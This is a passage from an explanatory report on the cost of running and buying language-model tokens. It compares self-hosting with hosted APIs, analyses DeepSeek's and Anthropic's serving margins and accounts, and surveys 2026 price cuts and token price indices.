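Most of the saving came from changing the model. During the GLM period, the developer used 906 million tokens, a seventeenth as many as with Claude. For GLM 5.3, the next version, Doubleword charges $1.40 per million input tokens, 28 cents per million cache reads and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the developer's tokens would have cost about $410, compared with $3,453 for the shared chips and their running costs. Without the discount for cache reads, they would have cost about $1,280.

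A very large user can still save a lot of money by running a model on its own hardware. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates the yearly cost of a conversational assistant with heavy traffic at $6 million through a closed API and $200,000 on the operator's own hardware. The estimate uses measured utilisation rather than full load. It leaves out engineers and model development, but these would have to cost $5.8 million a year to erase the saving. The paper gives no hosted price for the open-weight model, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from self-hosting.

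### A small model trained for one job

A company can also train a small model to do only one job. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with customer service procedures. Normally, a large model receives the whole procedure as instructions with every message. The researchers instead drew each procedure as a flowchart, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of conversations that followed it, and trained a small model on those conversations until it no longer needed the instructions.

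Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained to handle technical support and insurance claims. In 200 simulated conversations per task, it scored 87% to 98% as high as Claude did with full instructions, depending on the measure. Claude also played the customers and scored the conversations, though a second judge, GPT-4.1, gave similar results. The small model failed in 11% of the support conversations and 9% of the insurance ones. Training cost $50 to $80, and retraining after a change in procedure takes under an hour on eight H200s or three to four hours on one A100.

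Dennis and colleagues calculate that the small model's tokens cost about one sixty-fifth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They divide the $2.50 hourly rent of an A100 by published speeds of 15,000 input or 3,000 output tokens per second, which gives 5 cents per million input tokens and 23 cents per million output tokens. The corresponding prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are $3 and $15.

Nearly all of this saving comes from the smaller model. OpenRouter's price for the standard Qwen3-8B is also 5 cents for input, and 40 cents for output, so a customer could already pay 38 to 60 times less than for Claude, without running a machine. A host might charge more for a specially trained version, since it couldn't share that model among customers.

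The ratio also assumes that the machine is fully used. An A100 at $2.50 an hour costs $1,825 a month. Dennis and colleagues put the cost of a support conversation at 10.3 cents with Claude and about 0.03 cents with the small model. A company that rents the chip all month needs about 17,700 conversations that month to match Claude's cost, and more than 5 million to reach 0.03 cents each. They say the method pays for itself within 500 conversations, but that figure counts only the cost of training.

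Cheaper closed models shrink the advantage further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, according to Woolf. That is about twice the small model's cost at full load, but Luna is cheaper when the small model's utilisation is below about 46%. Luna would still need the instructions with every message, which multiplied Claude's token use by two to seven, but most of the extra tokens would be cache reads at 1 cent per million. Dennis and colleagues did not test Luna, so it is unknown whether it follows the procedures as well.

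Mistakes can matter more than any of these prices. If a failed conversation leads to a $5 phone call, one extra failure in every 50 conversations cancels the saving of 10 cents per conversation over Claude.

### A workstation for one person or a small office

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) argues that small firms should use gaming chips. It puts electricity at 0.1 to 0.5 cents per million tokens for short requests and hardware at another 1 to 5 cents over two years. Those costs depend on heavy use. A $2,000 chip costs $2.74 a day over two years, so it must process 55 million tokens a day to bring the hardware cost down to 5 cents per million. By the paper's own calculation, an RTX 5090 processing 1 million tokens a day would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to break even.

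If ten people in an office each ask 50 questions a day, and each question includes 4,000 tokens of documents and gets a 400-token answer, they use 44 million input tokens and 4.4 million output tokens in a month of 22 working days. Doubleword would charge $33 for this on Qwen3.8 27B, even if none of the input came from the cache.

A computer with an RTX 5090 might cost $4,000. Over four years, at a 10% cost of capital, that is $105 a month before electricity and repairs. One person asking questions at this rate would pay Doubleword $3.30 a month, so the office would need more than 30 people before the computer became cheaper, and by then they would often be waiting for one another.

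The computer makes more sense for long jobs that can run overnight. Pan and colleagues estimate that an RTX 5090 generates about 200 tokens per second with a model of this size. At that speed, it would take about 50 hours to generate 37 million tokens, for which Doubleword would charge about $110 at its standard rate. Doubleword's batch rate is half that, which doubles the amount of work needed to break even.

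The decision is easier for someone who already owns the computer for games or video editing. It can write a million tokens in 83 minutes with about 12 cents of electricity, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the host charges $3.

### Reasons other than cost

Some organisations self-host because they can't send their data to another company. Peng and colleagues note that using Claude means sending source code and other company data to Anthropic, which requires checks under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Keeping the model on an internal network simplifies compliance. But several departments may share the machine, and their data can end up in the same memory and logs, so the company still has to control who can see which data.

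A company that hosts open-weight models in the right country can sometimes meet the legal requirements, which saves the customer the cost of a machine. There may be few such companies to choose from, however. OpenRouter does not offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through its service for keeping requests inside the EU, and it marks one of the model's hosts as "provisional" because it hasn't finished reviewing that host's security.

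Self-hosting also lets the owner decide when the model changes. According to LLM Reference, a directory of models, DeepSeek now sends requests for the older "deepseek-v4-flash" to V4.1 Flash, so a customer's software can start using a different model without the customer changing anything. The new model might be better, but a hospital or bank that has tested one version may need to keep it. An owner can keep the old version for as long as the hardware runs, and can also avoid a provider's limits on requests per minute.

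A drawback of self-hosting is that open-weight models are not as good as the best closed ones. In July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. The difference was larger in Peng and colleagues' daily work, where repairs made up 46% of the developer's commits (saved changes to the code) with Claude and 75% with GLM. The longest run of consecutive repairs was 18 commits with Claude and 58 with GLM.

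The two periods differed in more than the model, because GLM also ran at 4-bit precision and with different agent software. The developer was the study's first author and knew what it was testing. The study identified repairs with a simple keyword search. GLM probably caused more of them, given its lower benchmark scores, but one developer's experience isn't enough to predict how many more to expect elsewhere.

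Whether switching to GLM saves money depends on labour costs. At 15 minutes per repair, the switch added 40.5 hours of work for the developer, which Peng and colleagues price at $35 an hour, a typical cost in Taiwan. The shared chips saved $5,332 on computing, so the switch would have lost money if labour cost more than about $132 an hour. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, that threshold falls to about $13.

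A company can also send hard tasks to the closed model and easy ones to its own machine. Peng and colleagues simulated this with their 613 commits. Sending the largest changes to Claude and the rest to GLM cut total costs by 26%, compared with 35% for GLM alone. But 65% of the commits would still have been repairs, compared with 49% for Claude alone, because GLM needed more repairs even on small changes.

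## Judging whether a provider's price covers its costs

Using a hosted model is often cheaper than running one on a private machine, but a buyer who relies on the host's price needs to know whether investors are subsidising it. People who argue about whether AI companies sell tokens at a loss are often counting different costs.

### Three tests of subsidy

Suppose a provider has many machines like the example server, each 60% busy. For every dollar it spends on answering requests, it spends another three on research, training, sales and everything else.

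| Test | What the price must cover | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | Electricity, on a machine with room to spare | $0.013 |
| Serving | The machines that answer requests, with their electricity, site and maintenance | $0.37 |
| Whole company | Serving, research, training, sales, and capacity for future customers | $1.48 |

At 10 cents per million tokens, the provider earns more by running its machines than by switching them off, but it can't afford to replace them. At 80 cents it can keep replacing them indefinitely, but investors must pay for more than half of its research and other spending. It has to charge more than $1.48 to cover all of its spending without investors.

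If investors stop covering its losses, a provider that charges less than the cost of serving must raise its prices or close. A provider whose price covers serving but not research can instead keep its price and cut research, at least until its customers leave for a better model.

### DeepSeek's account of one day

DeepSeek published figures for serving its V3 and R1 models over the 24 hours ending at noon on February 28, 2025. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 machines and a peak of 278, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the company's post. Each machine had eight H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for export to China. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, so the day cost 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2, or $87,072.

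Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the number of tokens. The last column shows the revenue those tokens would have brought in if every user had paid the price of R1, the more expensive model.

| | Billion tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
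| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own revenue total, before rounding, was $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. News reports widely repeated that percentage, but most companies compare profit with revenue, which gives a theoretical serving margin of 84.5%.

Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that DeepSeek's real income was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives three reasons: V3's prices were much lower than R1's, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek offered discounts at night. DeepSeek needed 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover its $87,072 in costs. It would have earned that much if customers had paid R1's prices for about one token in six, but the company didn't say how much it collected.

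Electricity was a much smaller cost. If each machine used as much power as the example server, at the same price, electricity for all of them cost about $5,200 that day, less than 1% of the theoretical revenue.

The $2 rent looks reasonable for the time. Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, put the rent of an H100 on a long reservation at $1.75 to $2.50 an hour. DeepSeek made a more generous assumption when it left out of the cost of serving the hours at night when it moved some machines to research. A company with no other work for them would have paid for all 278 machines all day. Counting all of them at a rent of $2.50, the theoretical margin would still be 76%.

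The cost was low partly because service was slow. Users got only 20 to 22 tokens per second, which allowed large batches. The whole system, including input processing, cost 52 cents per million output tokens. Serving was clearly profitable at R1's prices, but the calculation leaves out research and staff, so it can't show whether those prices would have covered the whole company's costs.

### What Anthropic's 85% margin measures

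Anthropic has published company-wide accounts. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a public sale of shares, and it added third-quarter results a week later. Much of the early coverage concerned an 85% margin, which Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presented as an answer to people who doubted the business.

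In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on the tokens it served to customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The remaining $13.9 billion, or 85% of revenue, is the serving margin, which has to pay for research, training, sales and administration.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis also cited a "compute margin" of 41% and an incremental margin of nearly 90%. 许, in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese-language account of their discussion, warns against treating the two as interchangeable. The compute margin presumably subtracts all computing, including research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the half-year, and subtracting it would leave 45% of revenue.

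The incremental margin is the share of each extra dollar of revenue left after paying the extra serving costs. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% in a year, so they must have been about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Revenue then grew by $15.1 billion and serving costs by $1.4 billion, which gives an incremental margin of about 91%.

The same figures give a serving margin of 12% for the first half of 2025. The claim that Claude's customers barely paid for their own tokens was therefore right at the time, but it was badly out of date a year later.

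The 85% serving margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that less than a third of the half-year's computing went to customers. If another $1 billion of that computing should have been counted as serving customers, the margin would be 79%.

Revenue needs checking too. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft at more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic records these sales gross, so its revenue includes any share the cloud companies keep. If they kept a fifth of these sales, and Anthropic didn't count that fifth as a cost of serving, its margin on the money it receives would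 be 84%, so this matters less than the division of computing.

Anthropic's prices cover marginal cost by a much wider margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that each megawatt used for inference now brings in more than $60 million, up from about $16 million a year earlier. If these figures are annual, as seems likely, electricity costs about 1% of the current revenue, since a megawatt for a full year costs $700,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

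### From profit to loss in one quarter

Anthropic roughly breaks even, although a serving margin of 85% would make most companies very profitable. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. The table covers the first three quarters of 2026 and combines figures from Parekh; Strauss and O'Reilly; Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026); Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026); and Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). The first quarter's revenue and computing figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter's.

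| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$567 million |

The operating result is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including research. Revenue covered those costs in the second quarter and fell 3% short in the third.

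Rijo reports that Anthropic gives two main reasons for its third-quarter loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It also recorded a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. Computing took a larger share of revenue, but other costs grew more slowly, and Dina notes that spending on staff fell slightly.

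The short-term computing may be a temporary problem. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. A 12% discount on that $5.0 billion would have erased the quarter's operating loss. But if Anthropic keeps growing faster than it planned, it will keep needing capacity at short notice.

Like passenger 51 on the coach, Anthropic's additional customers needed extra machines, and these cost more than the ones it already had.

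### Are customers paying for the research?

Some of the largest losses in the accounts have little to do with the price of tokens. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, including a $94 billion accounting charge, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly explain that investors had lent Anthropic money in exchange for notes that would turn into shares. The shares it owed became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

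An increase of about $22 billion in the charge on the notes accounts for nearly all of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) wrongly attributes the loss largely to computing. The operating loss, which already includes computing, was only $567 million.

In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, written in September before the public filing, Gruber (2026) dismissed the idea that Anthropic was profitable. Gruber objected that the company let the press report profits under accounting methods it wouldn't define, which was a fair complaint at the time. The October filing then reported an unaudited operating profit for the second quarter under standard accounting rules.

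Mowshowitz (2026) takes the opposite view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and calls Anthropic profitable. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. This suggests that investors have covered little of the cost of what customers have used so far.

Customers' payments alone did not quite cover Anthropic's costs. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the company had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the nine months, which it more than offset with $2.4 billion in interest and investment income. Most of that income came from investing cash that shareholders and lenders had supplied.

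Research at something like the present level is a regular cost of selling Anthropic's tokens. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic stopped developing models, it could keep its 85% margin only until customers moved to a competitor. A drug company might reasonably treat research as an investment in the future rather than a cost of current sales, since one discovery can bring in money for many years.

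This greatly affects how far prices could fall. If usage had stayed the same, Anthropic could have cut its average price by 85% in the first half of 2026 before losing money on serving. In the second quarter, its best so far, a cut of just over 8% would have wiped out its operating profit. Lower prices would increase usage, but the extra tokens would also require more machines.

A company that hosts open-weight models doesn't have to recover the cost of developing them, because another company paid for that. It can keep its prices close to the cost of serving the models without any subsidy, as long as developers keep giving their models away.

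### Paying for machines that haven't arrived

Even a company that covers this year's costs may have promised to spend more than its future customers will pay. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft. Anthropic typically orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and starts paying when the machines arrive, whether or not customers use them.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press, and about $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht.

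The $70 billion comes to $17.5 billion a quarter over the next year, slightly more than Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter. For computing to take 48% of revenue, as it did in the second quarter, revenue would have to average $36 billion a quarter over that year, a little over twice the third-quarter figure. By the same method, the $448 billion requires average revenue of $55 billion a quarter until the end of 2030. These estimates are rough because they count payments as costs in the period when they are made and ignore any machines Anthropic has yet to order.

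Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Doubling in a year is therefore less certain than the company's recent twelvefold annual growth in quarterly revenue would suggest.

Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers, but most of its customers have made no comparable commitments. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

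Anthropic can escape some of those commitments. Of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined in the October filing, $441 billion, or 70%, could not be cancelled. The SpaceX contracts can be ended with only 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SemiAnalysis analysts consider the burden manageable, partly because the share sale would leave Anthropic with about $200 billion in cash. That would cover nearly three years of payments at the next 12 months' rate, although the payments are due to rise.

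Suppliers also carry some of the risk. Dina describes a $63 billion arrangement in which banks and an investment firm fund a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic stops paying. The guarantee probably makes the financing cheaper, which lowers the cost of each token as long as Anthropic keeps paying. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing. If so, Anthropic can probably keep adding machines for some time before it is clear that customers will pay for them.

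### The thinner evidence on OpenAI

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Parekh expects it to go public in 2027, which would require it to publish them. Until then, outsiders can't say with confidence whether its prices cover its costs.

The best-known figures compare a provider's commitments with its annual revenue. In the SemiAnalysis discussion, one analyst said that OpenAI, at an earlier stage, had commitments of $1.4 trillion and annual revenue of about $20 billion, a ratio of 70. The analyst put Anthropic's ratio at about six, based on $500 billion of commitments and $80 billion of annual revenue. With the November total of $895 billion in commitments, it would be about 11. These ratios measure how much each company has bet on growth, not whether the prices customers pay today cover the cost of the tokens they use.

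Prices are weak evidence of whether a provider covers its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for input and output on their top public models. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent an average of 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. If that ratio also held for its top model at current prices, OpenAI's cost per token would have to be nearly seven times Anthropic's before OpenAI lost money on serving. A gap that large seems unlikely between two companies that can buy similar chips. But both cut prices in the autumn, and Anthropic's average covers many models, so the true multiple may be much lower.

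Competition could push down OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's published margins in mind. Some SemiAnalysis analysts think OpenAI will have to compete on price for a long time if it can't regain the lead in quality, while others believe its sales force, long contracts and customers' habit of using several models will protect it. A price war between companies with wide serving margins could last years without either selling tokens below the cost of serving them, but it would leave less money for research.

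### What a $200 subscription costs the seller

Subscriptions look like the clearest case of subsidy. By one estimate, a subscriber who pays $200 a month can get $14,000 worth of use at API prices, 70 times the fee. That amount is plausible, since the developer in Peng and colleagues' study used $8,785 worth of Claude in 28 days, mostly in cache reads.

However, the $14,000 is the API price of those tokens, not the cost of producing them. At Anthropic's first-half average cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving them would cost about $2,060. The seller would lose about $1,860 on this subscriber, a seventh of the $13,800 loss that the comparison with API prices suggests.

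Even $2,060 may be too high. Anthropic's revenue includes subscriptions and discounted contracts, so a token sold at full list price probably costs less than 15% of that price to serve. API prices can also change when costs don't. Claude Opus 5.5's lower rates would more than halve the bill in Peng and colleagues' study, so a subscriber with the same usage would seem to receive less than half the subsidy.

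Few subscribers use everything they can. If serving costs about 15 cents per dollar of usage at API prices, a $200 plan covers its serving costs as long as the average subscriber uses less than about $1,360 a month at those prices. If one subscriber in 20 uses $14,000 and the rest use $500, the average is $1,175, and serving costs average $173 per subscriber. If one in ten uses $14,000, serving costs rise to $273 per subscriber, and the plan loses money.

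Actual use varies widely. Armstrong reports that business users of Claude who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. People who choose a $200 plan are probably more like the heavy users than the light ones, so this plan may well be close to breaking even.

Anthropic's subscriptions as a whole probably cover their serving costs, even if the heaviest users cost more to serve than they pay. If businesses that pay by use brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue, about $3.2 billion came from everyone else, mainly individual subscribers. That is more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving all its customers. The conclusion may not hold if Anthropic counted a lot of the cost of serving subscribers elsewhere in its accounts.

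How much the heaviest users cost the company depends on when they use the model. Judging by the revenue per megawatt above, the electricity for $14,000 of use on idle machines would cost roughly $160, which the $200 fee would just cover. At busy times, the company has to rent more machines or turn away customers who would have paid the API price, so in a shortage a heavy subscriber can cost it far more than $2,060.

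### The figures Anthropic left out

Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic did not disclose how many tokens it served, or its revenue and cost per token. Nobody can calculate these figures from a margin alone. A company that sells a million tokens for $1 and spends 15 cents to serve them has an 85% margin, and so does one that sells them for $10 and spends $1.50. A buyer who wants to know how cheap tokens could become needs to know which of these companies Anthropic more closely resembles. DeepSeek's disclosure covered only one day, but it included token counts, so anyone can calculate the 52 cents.

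The filing also omits how much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered is installed or in use. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fall in revenue per dollar spent on computing comes from lower prices, more expensive machines, more research or idle chips.

Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to treat AI companies more like oil and gas producers, which already have to report their output, average price and average production cost. They also want a common definition of a token, because companies divide text in different ways. Anthropic would have reason to object, since a published cost per token would help competitors work out how far they could undercut it. The same figure would help investors and customers see how far Anthropic's price is from its costs.

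Reported profits will also become harder to compare over time. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion in five-year leases with Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread the cost over time.

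If a provider pays $105,519 a year for the example server as a service, the whole amount is an operating cost. If accountants treat the same payments as the purchase of a $400,000 machine on credit, the operating cost is $80,000 of depreciation a year, and the interest is recorded below operating profit. Operating profit is then $25,519 a year higher, although the provider pays the same cash and produces the same tokens. Total profit is lower in the first year, because $40,000 of interest brings the total cost to $120,000, but the interest shrinks in later years. If accountants treated all the Broadcom leases this way, at the same 10% interest, about $39 billion of the payments would never appear in Anthropic's operating costs.

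## Forecasting token prices

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their prices sharply in 2026. To judge whether prices will keep falling, a buyer first needs to know which price a forecast covers, because published price series measure different things and can move in opposite directions.

### Which price is falling

Some price series track the lowest price of a fixed level of performance, such as a particular score on a science test. Others track the price of the best model available, which improves every few months. The average price paid is customers' total spending divided by the number of tokens they bought. It changes when sellers change their prices or when customers switch models.

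*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by late 2025, but the average price per token had stayed roughly constant because customers had moved to better models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best models on a test was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew and wrote more reasoning.

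Despite its name, the Token Expenditure Index from the data company Silicon Data measures the average price of a million tokens. That price doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported the change as a doubling of spending on language models.

### The record up to 2025

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI published the best-known study of prices at fixed quality. Epoch took the scores of well-known models on six tests and, for each score, recorded each new low in the price of a model that matched it. It then fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices. Depending on the test and the score, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

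That figure depends heavily on the fitted line. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 outperformed it at 12 cents. Those prices imply a 27-fold fall per year. The fitted line starts higher, at $53, and ends lower, at 8 cents, which gives a fall of about 40-fold per year. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

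Prices per token can overstate the saving, because a newer model may write far more tokens to get the same score. Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of completing a whole test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted this equation to models that offered a better combination of price and score than earlier ones:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit rescales scores so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. With time measured in years, the cost of reaching a given score is multiplied by e^β₂ each year, so a β₂ of –2.3 means a tenfold annual fall. The estimated fall was 5- to 10-fold a year, but it varied with the score, from 1.7-fold for the lowest group of science scores to 31-fold for the highest.

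To separate the causes, they looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost. They divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year. They attribute this remainder to better algorithms in a broad sense, including smaller models and better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the estimate at 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

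Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell much more slowly when tracked by market tier instead of by fixed score. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. Models in each tier also improved as prices fell.

### From rising prices to a price war

Prices rose and limits tightened in early 2026. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) mentions a period of increases before prices were cut. Some increases didn't appear on price lists. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same rates as Opus 4.6, but The Decoder reports that it cost 30% to 40% more per task. Finout's *Claude Opus 4.8 Pricing 2026* notes that Opus 4.7 also changed how text is split into tokens, which can raise a bill even at the same rates.

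In April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, a popular agent program from another developer, and moved that use to pay-per-token billing. An Anthropic manager explained that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). Heavy OpenClaw users would have seen this as a large price rise, even though no listed price had changed.

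The cuts began in China. In late May, DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%, and Xiaomi then cut some of its prices by up to 99%, according to Global Times. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google also made its subscriptions cheaper, cutting its top plan from $250 to $200 a month in May and its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June.

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms both cuts. In August, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5's temporary launch price permanent, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months. Most of the prices below come from Woolf's timeline. The new Opus prices match those in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, and Anthropic lists the same cache-read price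 for Fable 5.1.

| Date | Change | Input | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, price cut | $1.00 → $0.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 | $6.00 → $1.20 |
| September 1 | Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | $10 (no change) | $1.00 → $0.25 | $50 (no change) |
| September 22 | Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | $5 → $4 | $0.50 → $0.20 | $25 → $20 |
| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $0.40 → $0.20 | $20 → $10 |
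| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 → $0.10 | $0.02 → $0.01 | $1.20 → $0.50 |
| September 29 | GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 (no change) | $0.20 → $0.10 | $10 (no change) |

Prices fell much less for the best models than for the models below them. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in June, and its successor Fable 5.2 costs $40. The price of a given level of quality fell faster. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work, so three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, a customer could get roughly the same quality for 60% less.

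Some prices rose during the same months. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026) records that in August the host Chutes raised its price for DeepSeek V4 Flash from 14 to 44 cents for input and from 28 cents to $1.32 for output. DeepSeek also raised its prices before it introduced off-peak rates that month. But most changes to coding subscriptions benefited customers. TokenPlans counted 66 changes for the better and 12 for the worse between early August and September 20.

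### What the price indices measure

Several companies now publish an average price per million tokens. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* covers more than 300 models and weights each by use. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, tracks what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the tokens that passed through its service. The table also includes Vercel's index and some figures from *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026).

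| Index | Starting point | Later reading | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | $2.07 in late May | $0.65 on November 21 | 69% |
| Ramp | $1.22 in late February | about $0.63 in October | 48% |
| Vercel | April | autumn | 57% |
| OpenRouter | early January | late November | 84% |

In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the peak at $1.15 in March rather than $1.22 in February, so Ramp may have revised its data. The percentages in the table cover different periods, and only Silicon Data's and Ramp's are measured from a peak.

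Silicon Data says its index can move for three reasons: sellers change their prices, customers switch to cheaper or more expensive models, or the set of models and the kind of work changes. Customers switched models on a large scale in 2026. On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. The shift to open-weight models can't explain the fall in Ramp's index, because that index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies cut their prices, and many of their customers moved to mid-range models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by early September businesses were paying OpenAI an average of 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents.

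Cache reads can lower the average price per token even if list prices and models stay the same. At GPT-6.1 Sol's rates, a million tokens of chat cost $4.00 if three quarters are new input and the rest output. A million tokens of agent work cost about 28 cents if 95% are cache reads, 4% new input and 1% output. If a company starts with only chat and adds agents until they use 90% of its tokens, its average price falls by 84%, though its total spending rises.

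OpenRouter's data show both effects. Between January and November, the average price fell from $1.00 to 12 cents for customers running agents. It halved even for customers who used the models more like a person in a chat, from 82 to 41 cents.

Caching also explains why businesses pay much less than list prices suggest. In April, Ramp found that they paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, when the list prices were $5 for new input and $25 for output.

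An index that weights models by spending can be much higher than the average price customers pay. Suppose customers buy 90 million tokens at 10 cents per million and 10 million at $5 per million. They pay an average of 59 cents per million, but weighting the two prices by spending gives $4.25. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) weights list prices this way and assumes no caching. On October 22 it was $5.11, up 9% in a week, while Silicon Data's index was just under $1.

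### Why prices fell

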